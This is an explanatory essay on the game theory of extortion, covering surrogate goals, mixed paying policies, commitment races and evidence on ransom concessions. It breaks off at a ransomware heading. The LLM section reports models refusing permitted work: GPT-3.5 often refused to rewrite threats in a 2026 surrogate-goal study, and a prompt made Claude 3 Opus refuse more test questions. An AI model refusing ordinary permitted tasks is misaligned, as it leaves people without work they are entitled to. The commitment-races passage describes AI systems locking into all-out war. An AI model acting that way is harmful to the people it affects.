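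Bob sees only the message addressed to him. Suppose he is sure that if he refuses, Alice will press the button when other targets are watching and not otherwise. If he thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an audience, refusing costs him $2,000 on average and he should pay. If he thinks the chance is one in twenty, refusing costs him $500 on average and he should not. Knowing exactly how much Alice would pay to press the button wouldn't tell him which case he is in, and Alice has a reason to claim a large audience. Even a proven record of never paying may not protect him. Armstrong points out that an extorter can gain by punishing someone he knows will never give in, because doing so sends a message to other targets.

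A reputation for carrying out threats can also hurt the threatener. Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, in which someone threatens to wreck a deal unless the other side improves its offer. A negotiator known for wrecking deals gets fewer and worse offers, because his partners can go elsewhere. Victims of extortion, such as a shopkeeper threatened with arson, can't avoid the threatener so easily. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that threats damage the threatener's reputation more often than they help it, with gangsters and school bullies as possible exceptions. The two views are compatible if most threateners also depend on people who deal with them by choice.

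The number of threateners and targets also matters. If a government is the only target of many terrorist groups, a group gains no reputation with other targets by killing a hostage, while the government has a strong reason to be known for refusing to pay. When there are many threateners and many targets, Armstrong finds the outcome hard to predict, and a threatener may attack or hold back for reasons unrelated to the particular target.

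### Surrogate goals

A target who can't find out k may still be able to change what he loses when a threatener follows through. He can adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose defeat does no real harm, in the hope that threateners will threaten it instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's web page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 post by Baumann.

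Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an agent who fears death threats and so makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay him, because the prospect horrifies her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

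Ideally, r, g and k stay the same, so the threatener has no reason to object. Only h changes, falling to zero by the standards of the target's original goals. Several things have to go right for this to happen:

- The new goal must not distract the target when nobody is threatening her. A platinum sphere of that exact size almost never turns up by accident.
- The threatener must believe in it. This is awkward because a target who really does hate the sphere would prefer to keep that secret, so it is easier to announce the change before making it.
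- Threatening the new goal must be about as attractive as threatening the old one. If it is less attractive, the threatener will return to the old one, and may punish the target for trying to weaken her position. If it is more attractive, the target invites more threats.

People can't easily rewrite their own goals, so Baumann expects the method to suit advanced AI systems better. He tentatively suggests that anger at flag burning may work a little like a surrogate goal for a country's success.

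Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that a surrogate goal is unstable. An agent who now dreads platinum spheres has the same reason as before to protect herself from threats, so she may adopt a second surrogate goal or try to get rid of the first. Baumann replies that she could commit herself to keeping the new goal, though he admits it is unclear how. He sees no such difficulty for an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which chooses the best overall policy instead of the best act at each moment. It could keep its original goals and treat threats about spheres as serious.

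Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves everyone at least as well off however they would otherwise have played. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to swerve. If neither swerves, each gets −9. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. Before playing, they sign a binding agreement that turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Each player then gets −2 in a crash, while a player who swerves alone gets 3 and his opponent still gets 5. These payoffs are possible because the full game has an outcome with a total payoff of 8 that the players would never reach by themselves. Since the agreement preserves the strategic structure, they should play as before, and they don't have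 to agree on who would have backed down. But they need to know each other's payoffs to write the agreement, and Bob doesn't know Alice's.

### When the two sides are unsure of each other

If Bob knew exactly what each threat would cost Alice, he could choose a surrogate goal that was one dollar cheaper for her to attack, and she would always target that goal instead. Baumann wrote two short papers in December 2019 on what happens when Bob and Alice know less.

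Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers a threatener who is unsure how vulnerable the target is. Let Xi be her estimate of his vulnerability through his initial goal, Xs her estimate for the surrogate, and U(x) her benefit from threatening someone with vulnerability x. She aims at the surrogate only if its expected benefit is higher:

E[U(Xs)] > E[U(Xi)]

Suppose Alice is certain that Bob's vulnerability through his money is 100. Her benefit from a threat is the square root of his vulnerability to it, so threatening his money gives her 10. She thinks there is an even chance that his hatred of spheres is an act, in which case his vulnerability to them is zero. She will threaten him with a sphere instead only if his vulnerability is above 400 when the hatred is real. His average vulnerability to spheres is then above 200, so Bob has to make himself more than twice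 as vulnerable on average to overcome her doubt.

Baumann's own examples use lognormal distributions, which suit a quantity that is the product of many independent factors. If U(x) is x to the power a, the condition becomes

μs + aσs²/2 > μi + aσi²/2

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the logarithm of vulnerability. Suppose Alice is certain about the initial goal and σs² is 1. If a is one half, the surrogate's average vulnerability must be about 28 percent higher than the original's. If U(x) is instead 1 − 1/x, so that threatening a nearly invulnerable target is disastrous for her, it must be about 2.7 times as high.

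The extra vulnerability weakens Bob's bargaining position, and he has little control over σs² because it measures Alice's doubts. The problem disappears if her benefit rises in proportion to vulnerability. If it rises faster and she is certain about the initial goal, uncertainty makes the surrogate more attractive. Baumann does not claim to know which case is realistic.

The other paper, Baumann's model of private information, assumes that only the threatener knows what each threat would cost her. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* puts this first among the obstacles to surrogate goals. Alice attacks whichever goal is cheaper for her. If that is the surrogate, Bob avoids the real harm, but her lower cost strengthens her bargaining position. Baumann measures this effect with the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains relative to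 no agreement. If the threat is fully credible, Bob pays (h − k)/2, where h is the harm to him and k is Alice's cost of carrying out the threat, so each dollar off her cost adds 50 cents to his payment.

The table applies the model to four surrogates. It assumes that the two costs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of $500. It also assumes that the threat is fully credible but has only a 5 percent chance of ending in harm, because Bob usually pays.

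| Average cost to Alice of attacking the surrogate | Threats that it deflects | Expected harm avoided | Extra payment | Bob's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 more than the original | 24% | $120 | $50 | $70 |
| The same | 50% | $250 | $141 | $109 |
| $500 less | 76% | $380 | $300 | $80 |
| $1,000 less | 92% | $461 | $513 | −$52 |

Bob can't have both a high chance of deflecting the threat and a negligible loss of bargaining power. In this example he does best with a surrogate that deflects only about half of all threats. If the harm were $100,000 instead of $10,000, the best of the four would be the surrogate that costs Alice the least to attack. This is why Baumann still thinks using a surrogate may be worthwhile against very large threats.

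### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and four co-authors published the first experiments on the idea, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn the threatener's own money exactly as they would to a threat of real harm. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him, at a stated cost to itself, or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model that gives in to the threat of rumours a quarter of the time should give in to the threat of burning money equally often.

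The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure in which a model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the final response can't be affected by the knowledge that the real threat is harmless.
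- The same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand, and collected 20 responses to each threat. For the main fine-tuning tests, they trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. They scored each method by the squared difference between how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat and how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one, corrected for chance variation between samples.

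In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore defined the original behaviour with instructions telling the models to give in to severe, credible threats and ignore silly ones.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, and it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios under the three-step procedure. Fine-tuning it on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning on those of the more capable GPT-4.

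The researchers also tested whether these methods changed how the models responded to burning money when nobody was making a threat. They wrote 1,216 scenarios, 950 about accidental fires and 266 about deliberate burning, often as performance art. The three-step procedure changed the probability that a model would act to save the money by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. On balance the researchers favour the three-step procedure, which also had little or no effect on scores in general tests of ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of those tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores.

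These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may follow the simple prompt better. A more basic limitation is that no threatener in the experiments could choose between threats. The scenarios fixed the threat in advance and made both versions equally costly, which removes the uncertainty in Baumann's models. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. They also expect realistic threats to be harder to translate. For example, the victim of a smear campaign can run advertisements in reply, but the equivalent response to someone burning his own money is unclear.

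## Paying policies that do not invite threats

Bob can discourage threats without changing his goals by limiting how often he pays. Always paying attracts everyone who has a button and can predict him, while always refusing can hurt him badly if somebody threatens him anyway. Alice profits on average from a threat only if he pays more often than her threshold, k/(g + k), which is one third of the time here. He can therefore pay slightly less often than that and still give her no reason to threaten him.

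### The ultimatum game

Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* builds a general strategy on this idea. Its main technique comes from *planecrash*, an online story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which children learn it by playing the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split $10. If the other player accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything.

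Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If he accepts anything above zero, a proposer who knows this will offer him $1. If he rejects everything below $5, a proposer who knows this will offer $5, but the responder will get nothing from people who honestly think $4 is fair.

Yudkowsky's solution is to reject unfair offers just often enough that the proposer doesn't profit from making them. An offer of $4 out of $10 leaves $6 for the proposer. If the responder accepts it slightly less than five times in six, the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 he would have been certain to get by making a fair offer. In general, the responder accepts an offer of x dollars, where x is below 5, with a probability just under 5/(10 − x).

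| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% of the time | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

In the story, the gap below the break-even point widens as offers get worse, so a greedier proposer does slightly worse. The rejections only remove the profit from asking for too much. They are not revenge, since a low offer may be an honest mistake.

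A reader of Samin's post suggested the neater rule of accepting an offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. Samin agreed that nobody can exploit this rule. But it accepts $4 out of $10 only 40 percent of the time, and it rejects half of all fair offers.

### Chicken

The same method works when refusal does real damage. Samin uses a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 if they crash. If only one driver swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. Samin takes 2 as the fair payoff because each driver would average 2 if they tossed a coin to decide who swerves.

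If the other driver commits herself to going straight, Samin's strategy is to swerve 97 percent of the time. She then gains 5 in 97 cases out of 100 and loses 100 in the other three, for an average gain of 1.85, which is less than she would get by tossing the coin. The driver who follows this strategy averages about −4, which is worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving but far better than the −100 from never giving in.

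A small change would make her commitment worth making. It would be enough for him to swerve 98 percent of the time, which would give her an average of 2.9, or for him to keep to 97 percent if she lost only 50 in a crash. He therefore has to know her payoffs quite well to choose the right percentage.

### When Alice's costs are unknown

Bob usually doesn't know the threatener's payoffs. Samin's rule for a target with no information about them is not to give in. A target with some information can give in openly, but only with a probability so low that he is certain this policy doesn't reward the threat.

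Alice's gain is clear enough, because she is asking for $1,000. How often Bob can pay therefore depends on what he knows about k, her cost of carrying out the threat:

| What Bob knows about k | How often he can pay |
|---|---|
| It is $500 | Just under one time in three |
| It may be as low as $100 | Just under one time in eleven |
| It may be zero | Never |

Requiring certainty is demanding because Bob must plan for the cheapest threat he can't rule out. He must also know that Alice is committed, because the threshold applies only if she is. Taken literally, the rule means that most real targets should never pay.

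One important exception is a bank that tells borrowers to pay the mortgage or lose the house. A reader warned that people who ignore threats on principle will fare badly in this case, and Samin agreed. The bank isn't making a threat in his sense if it repossesses houses to recover its money and nobody arranged its incentives to pressure borrowers.

The exception explains why a low k can be a reason either to refuse or to pay. If Alice neither gains nor loses by pressing the button, her only reason to write to Bob is the hope of payment, and he should remove that hope by refusing. If she gains from pressing it, as Baumann's model of private information allows, she may threaten him whatever he does. Refusing then doesn't deter her, and paying is worthwhile if it makes her stop. Bob needs to know whether she would still have threatened him if she had been sure he would refuse.

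### Threateners whom no policy deters

Some people may threaten Bob whatever his policy is. Let u be the share of these unresponsive threateners among everyone who might threaten him. The following arithmetic is only illustrative and rests on several assumptions:

- Each potential threatener makes at most one threat, and making it is free.
- They can all predict exactly how often Bob pays.
- Anyone who threatens him is committed to pressing the button if he refuses and sparing him if he pays.
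- Carrying out the threat costs each of them $500, and Bob can't tell which of them are unresponsive.

| Bob's policy | Who threatens him | Average loss per potential threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | Unresponsive threateners | $10,000 × u |
| Pay just under one time in three | Unresponsive threateners | About $7,000 × u |
| Always pay | Everyone | $1,000 |

The $7,000 is one third of the $1,000 payment plus two thirds of the $10,000 harm. Always refusing beats always paying only if u is below 10 percent. The mixed policy beats always refusing if there are any unresponsive threateners, and it beats always paying if u is below about 14 percent. If u is 12 percent, for example, Bob loses an average of $1,200 by always refusing, $1,000 by always paying and about $840 by mixing.

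He should avoid anything in between. If he pays half the time, everyone threatens him and half of them press the button, which costs him $5,500 per potential threatener. Once he pays often enough to attract everyone, he is better off paying every time.

Relaxing the assumptions can change the answer a good deal. Suppose bluffers also write to Bob whenever there is some chance of payment, because they lose nothing by asking. The mixed policy gives each bluffer about $333 on average, while always refusing gives them nothing. If bluffers are more than nine times as common as unresponsive threateners, Bob does better by always refusing than by mixing.

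Suppose instead that a few responsive threateners have a k of only $100. Paying one time in three attracts them. Paying one time in eleven keeps them away, but it raises Bob's average loss to each unresponsive threatener from $7,000 to about $9,200. The lower rate reduces his overall average loss only if the responsive threateners with a k of $100 are at least about 30% as common as the unresponsive ones. So Samin's requirement of certainty can be too strict if Bob wants to minimise his average loss and has a rough idea of how common each type of threatener is.

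What unresponsive threateners do once they have the money also matters. *Calculating Terror* (Laster 2013) adapts a model from *Modeling Hostage-Taking* (Nax 2008) to study hostage-taking with two types of terrorist. A "kidnapper" takes hostages only if he expects the government to meet his demands. A "killer" always takes hostages and kills them, even if the government concedes. One type of government refuses everybody, and the other wants to bargain with kidnappers but not with killers.

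In Bob's terms, the killer is both an unresponsive threatener and an unconditional harmer. If half of the unresponsive threateners are killers, always refusing is better than always paying until u reaches 20 percent, rather than 10 percent. If all of them are killers, always refusing is better however many there are. Threateners whom Bob can't deter therefore give him a reason to pay only if paying would stop them from harming him.

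### Whether anyone can see the policy

Bob's policy can deter Alice only if she knows about it. A policy of paying just under a third of the time is harder to communicate than a flat refusal. One reader asked Samin how anyone could announce such a policy in real life without getting into trouble for gambling with lives. Samin replied that public statistics on what the target did in similar situations might work as well as throwing dice on live television. He added that openly refusing every time may make more sense for some kinds of threats.

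Such a record is a rough guide, though. If Bob pays 30 percent of the time and receives 20 threats, there is about a 23 percent chance that he will have paid at least eight of them. Anyone looking at that record would guess he pays at least 40 percent of the time and think him worth threatening. And if his policy works, he will rarely receive threats, so the record will grow slowly. He can allow for this by paying only a quarter of the time, which seems a cheap safety margin because it raises his average loss to an unresponsive threatener from $7,000 to $7,750.

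Alice may also doubt that Bob will stick to his policy. When the dice tell him to refuse, he has to accept $10,000 of harm to save $1,000, and she may expect him to roll again. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* includes Schelling's remedy, a penalty on paying blackmail, which can protect a victim if it is severe and certain enough. Any fine above $9,000 would make paying cost Bob more than the harm. But it would also rule out paying in the one case in three where his policy calls for it. To keep the mixed policy, he would have to give both the dice and the money to someone Alice can't frighten.

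Alice may also be able to repeat her demand before pressing the button. If Bob rolls again each time, three requests give her a 70 percent chance of getting the money. To keep that chance below one third, he could pay each request with a probability of only about one in eight.

Haggling makes this harder. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game accepts some unfair first offers but, after rejecting one, considers only fair offers. Samin points out that a proposer could open by demanding $9, get it about half the time, and settle for $5 otherwise, for an average of $7. One of his suggestions is to reject every offer until the other side won't improve it any further, and to randomise only whether to accept the final one. The reader who had raised the problem wasn't satisfied, because people sometimes improve an offer after learning something new, and it is hard to tell them from people who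 were holding back.

### Disputes over what is fair

The strategy starts from a fair outcome, but the two sides may disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One might consider it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives. The other might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, their resolutions lock them into all-out war.

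The two standards can produce very different splits. Suppose Alice and Bob are partners in a venture. Alice can take up to $50 without affecting Bob's $100. After that, every extra dollar for her costs him two, so the most she can take is $100, which leaves him nothing. The Nash solution gives $50 to Alice and $100 to Bob, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about $67 each.

If Alice insists on $67 and Bob has committed to fighting anyone who asks for more than $50, the venture collapses. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Bob agrees slightly less than 75 percent of the time. Alice then averages slightly less than the $50 he thinks she deserves, and they lose about a quarter of their deals. An advantage of this strategy is that it limits the damage without requiring anyone to settle who is right.

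The damage may be greater when a dispute involves more than one sum of money. A reader argued that in complicated real disputes the strategy could waste almost as much as never giving in, unless people revise their idea of fairness when others keep rejecting it. But a target who revises under pressure may become exploitable again. Samin would allow revision among children who are still learning to play together. He thinks adults dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise at all, and certainly not towards an unequal split. Refusing to revise protects them from exploitation but doesn't prevent the waste from rejected deals.

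Fairness affects Bob's original problem too. The threshold of one third assumes that Alice deserves nothing. If Bob accepts that he owes her $400 and would pay it willingly, he can meet a demand for $1,000 just under 60 percent of the time, because threatening him would still net her less than $400 on average.

### Racing to commit

Alice might try to get around Bob's policy by committing herself before he has chosen one. Kokotajlo describes agents who weigh only the expected consequences of their acts, and don't care how they came to face a choice, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to anyone who has already committed. Each therefore wants to commit first, as in Chicken, where the first driver to throw out his steering wheel wins, but both crash if they do it at the same time.

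Which agent comes first in the race depends on how much each has learned about the other when it makes its choice, and has little to do with clock time. The race therefore rewards agents for committing before they have thought much, when they are most likely to commit to something foolish.

Samin replies that a target needn't care who committed first. If a proposer has bound himself to offer $4, the responder still accepts slightly less than five times in six, so the proposer gains nothing by binding himself. If everyone responded this way, there would be no point in racing to commit first.

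A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk objected that Alice can reason the same way. A threatener who makes threats no matter what gives targets a reason to pay, just as a target who refuses no matter what gives threateners a reason to leave him alone. Cooperation among targets might make a world without threats more likely, but other factors might make it less likely.

In Bob's case, the stakes favor Alice. A failed threat costs her $500 and him $10,000, so she risks less by committing. Suppose each of them has to commit without knowing what the other has done. Alice profits from committing to threaten if more than a third of the targets she might meet give way to committed threateners. Bob does better by committing to refuse than by always paying only if fewer than 10 percent of the threateners he might meet have committed themselves, or fewer than about 14 percent if he uses the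 mixed policy.

Samin's case also depends on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if its decision also determines what others predict it will do. One reader asked whether anyone could state such a theory precisely enough to derive these results, and another recalled Yudkowsky saying about a year earlier that this was an open problem. It is plausible that such agents would follow the strategy, but nobody has proved it.

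*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposes that an agent resist the other side's influence by not simulating that side until after making a commitment. Its author thought this would be easy, but then found what he called a potentially fatal flaw. He now claims only that his solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster.

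### Threateners who turn themselves to stone

If unresponsive threateners are more likely to be paid, a responsive one has a reason to become unresponsive. Samin anticipates this with the example of a stone with "Threat" written on it, which stands for a player whose behaviour is fixed and whose payoffs are known. He would treat the stone exactly like any other threatener, because people will throw more stones at a target who gives in to them.

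A reader objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards him will surely swerve, and will do the same for a charging animal that is too stupid to predict him. Threateners then have an incentive to look like boulders. Samin answered that the driver should swerve if doing so doesn't bring more boulders, and refuse if somebody made the boulder to make him swerve. Another reader added that a person who turns herself into a boulder for one encounter and collects the profit afterwards is still an agent, and so is one who sends a minion. Companies do something similar when they use customer service staff who have no authority to discuss terms.

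The distinction is sound, but it may not help Bob much even when he knows where the boulder came from. Suppose Alice can bind herself to threaten ten people, including him, without finding out which of them pay. If the other nine always pay, she makes $8,500 even though Bob refuses. She made herself unresponsive on purpose, and by Samin's rule he should refuse, but refusing costs him $10,000 and doesn't deter her. She would lose money only if at least seven of the ten refused. Bob's refusal makes sense as part of a policy that many targets share, or if he thinks the others reason as he does, but is hard to justify if he is the only one refusing.

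### Vows never to negotiate

Some governments, including those of the United States and Israel, have adopted the simplest policy and declared that they will never negotiate with hostage-takers. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to ask when a government would want to bind itself in this way. As Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the game in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists attack if they expect to gain on average. If they succeed, the government either concedes or refuses.

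The vow can fail because the government makes it before knowing who the hostages will be, and therefore how much it would lose by refusing to pay. Suppose the ransom is always $1 million, and the government values the standing it would lose by breaking the vow at another $20 million. In nine cases out of ten, it values the loss of the hostages at $5 million, so it keeps its word. In the tenth, the hostages are schoolchildren or senior officials and it values their loss at $50 million, so it pays.

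Terrorists who can't choose their hostages would then collect 10 percent of the time. If a refusal costs them $500,000, they need a one-third chance of payment to break even, so the vow still deters them. If it costs them $100,000, they need only about a 9 percent chance, so the vow doesn't deter them, even though the government meant it. Terrorists who can pick out the most valuable hostages would collect every time.

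According to Sandler and Arce, the model implies that a vow works only under four conditions:

- The terrorists believe it.
- Neither side is uncertain about the payoffs.
- The terrorists gain only if the government meets their demands.
- The government spends enough on protection to prevent any successful hostage-taking.

They regard all four as doubtful in practice. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. Fanatical groups may attack even when they believe the vow, because a failed mission still brings them publicity or martyrdom. They then gain from carrying out the threat, which makes them unresponsive threateners.

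A government could make its vow more credible with a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for breaking it, which is Schelling's penalty on a larger scale. It might also want to protect its reputation over many incidents. Laster reads Lapan and Sandler's results as suggesting that maintaining a reputation for never conceding could be the best policy when the game repeats, but notes that they don't analyse the repeated game in detail.

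*To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question* presents a more pessimistic model, in which a strict refusal to negotiate never lowers the government's costs. But costs in that model rise faster for the government than for its opponents, which makes holding out unattractive from the start. Nax finds it paradoxical that game theorists advise refusing despite evidence that refusing hasn't worked. One explanation is the killers he describes, who take hostages whatever the government has vowed.

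## Evidence from kidnapping, ransomware and laboratory experiments

So far Bob has had to guess p, q and how many further threats each payment attracts. Researchers have tried to measure these quantities using data from hostage-takings, ransomware attacks and laboratory games, but few studies measure more than one.

### Concessions and later kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated how concessions affected later kidnappings by terrorists between 1978 and 2013. Their model treats kidnappings as random events whose average rate can jump at certain dates, which they also estimated. Concessions led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the victims' countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period.

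Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives the share of cases in which somebody made concessions:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Eight of the ten countries in the last row also belong to the EU, so the last two rows describe largely the same governments. Countries also differ less in practice than in their official policies. Even the countries with a reputation for paying made concessions in fewer than a quarter of cases.

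Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, quotes Sandler's rule of thumb that a country that gets one hostage back by giving in will lose roughly one more. Terrorists had kidnapped 84 Americans since 2001, more than people of any other nationality, and Sandler thought Americans would remain the main target whatever their government did. He did not claim that refusing to give in keeps people safe. In Bob's terms, many of the Americans' kidnappers are unresponsive threateners.

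The main worry about the study is that concessions may not have caused the rise in kidnappings. A government can give in only after someone has taken its citizens, so a growing terrorist group may produce more kidnappings and more concessions even if the concessions encourage no further kidnappings. Jenkins mentions that al-Qaeda took a number of its victims in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to catch than Americans or Britons. A wave of kidnappings there would make the countries that pay look like the preferred targets. Records of concessions are also unreliable because governments deny paying.

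Other researchers found no sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. Jenkins reports that Loertscher and Milton (2015) concluded that nationality affected what happened to hostages of jihadist groups but not who became one. France, which reportedly pays ransoms, had seen no noticeable increase in kidnappings. A 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages by the think tank New America also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken.

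These comparisons don't show how many Americans would have become hostages if the United States had paid, and they don't fully account for how many people from each country were within kidnappers' reach. They could also miss an increase in kidnappings caused by ransoms. If kidnappers grab any Westerner they can find and check passports later, a French ransom makes it more profitable to kidnap Americans too, so kidnappings would rise without French citizens becoming a larger share of the victims. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility.

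### Following countries over time

*Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) looked at where attacks happened instead of where the victims came from. Its data covered 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. About a third of these incidents involved negotiations, and the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted in 16 percent.

Researchers combined the numbers of incidents, deaths and hostages into one index for each country and year. To reduce the risk of mistaking a cause for an effect, they estimated the influence of negotiations from the share of incidents that involved them in earlier periods. A rise of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with an increase of about 10 percent in the total number of incidents, deaths and hostages.

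Arin and colleagues' figures also don't support their conclusion that failed negotiations encourage terrorists more than successful ones. They base it on elasticities, which compare percentage changes. The elasticity is 0.72 for all negotiations and 0.37 for successful ones, but the gap is mostly because negotiations are twice as common as successes, so a 1 percent rise adds twice as many. A rise of 10 percentage points in either rate has almost the same estimated effect. They do have some evidence that the outcome matters less than the decision to negotiate, because the success rate had no significant effect when they included both rates together.

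The effect also varies between countries. In monthly data for three countries with frequent attacks, an unexpected increase in negotiations was followed by more terrorism in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia. A target who knows only the average effect could therefore be wrong about whether negotiating raises or lowers terrorism.

### News of a prisoner exchange

*Captivating News in Colombia* (Aparicio and Jetter, 2020) deals better with the problem of causation, though it studies the hope of a concession rather than an actual one. The Colombian rebel group FARC held the politician Íngrid Betancourt from February 2002 to July 2008. During those years, Colombia recorded 213 political kidnappings and 2,727 for ransom. Newspapers discussed a possible exchange of imprisoned FARC members for political hostages, which would have made such hostages more valuable to the group.

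Journalists might write more about an exchange because they expect more kidnappings, so a correlation between news coverage and later kidnappings would be weak evidence that the coverage caused them. Aparicio and Jetter therefore studied changes in coverage caused by disasters in countries where many Colombians lived. On days when more people died in these disasters, Colombia's main newspaper printed less about the exchange, and the disasters gave FARC no obvious reason to change its plans.

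One extra article about the proposed exchange raised political kidnappings to an estimated 2.9 times their daily average over the next ten days and reduced kidnappings for ransom by an estimated one-third. Ransom kidnappings were about 13 times as common as political ones, so the total probably fell. Articles opposing the exchange had much the same effect as articles supporting it, and the exchange never took place.

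FARC evidently responded to what it expected to gain, as the threshold for a profitable threat implies, but partly by switching from one kind of victim to another. Someone who counted only political hostages would miss that switch. Bob could make the same mistake if he judged his policy only by how many people threatened him and ignored threats that had shifted to others.

Jenkins describes a similar switch in Argentina in the 1970s. The government refused to bargain, so guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. Their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring them more than $1 million, a sum that a guerrilla group in Uruguay needed about 30 bank robberies to raise.

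### Kidnappers who want something else

A policy on paying ransoms can't deter kidnappers who don't want payment. Liu and Eisner (2024), in *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, point out that a vast number of kidnappings are not followed by any demand. Jenkins adds that some groups make demands they expect the government to reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government. Others use hostages as shields against attack or to get publicity. These captors may be unconditional harmers who look like conditional threateners when they make demands.

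Jenkins thinks that the amount of kidnapping depends more on what happens to the kidnappers than on whether ransoms are paid. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely. In Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, kidnappings declined after the authorities destroyed the groups responsible, although the three countries had different policies on concessions. Refusing to pay lowers a kidnapper's chance of getting a ransom, but the risk of arrest makes kidnapping less attractive whether or not anyone pays.

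### What refusing cost the hostages

A study of how concessions affect later kidnappings does not measure their effect on the person already in captivity. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* allows a rough estimate of that effect. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the EU, one in three Britons and one in four Americans. If paying were the only difference between the Europeans and the Americans, it would lower a hostage's probability of not coming home by 55 percentage points, from 75% to 20%.

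Jihadists killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of those from other Western countries, according to Loertscher and Milton. The gap probably overstates the effect of refusing to pay. Jenkins thinks hatred of the United States explains much of it, and a captor who wants revenge may kill an American even if someone offers a ransom. Hostility can't easily explain the whole gap, though, since jihadists also regard France as an enemy and release far more of its citizens. The 12 percent figure also includes some European hostages for whom governments didn't pay.

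These rates can still show how much depends on the disputed effect on later kidnappings. Suppose a government cares only about how many of its citizens fail to come home. It can pay for one hostage now and refuse for any others whom the payment puts in danger. If m is the number of additional kidnappings the payment causes, paying is better when

0.20 + 0.75 × m < 0.75

which means that m must be below about 0.73. Sandler's rule of thumb puts m at about 1, so the government should refuse. If the researchers who find no effect are right, m is close to zero and it should pay. If hostility towards Americans accounts for half of the 55-point gap, the limit falls to about 0.37.

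The calculation leaves out the possibility that the ransom will pay for other attacks. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* accepts that ransoms have given terrorist groups large sums but argues that kidnapping Westerners was a minor source of income for the Islamic State. Ransoms made up at most an estimated 4 percent of the group's income in 2014. The share could be much larger for a smaller group without income from oil or taxes.

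### Ransomware

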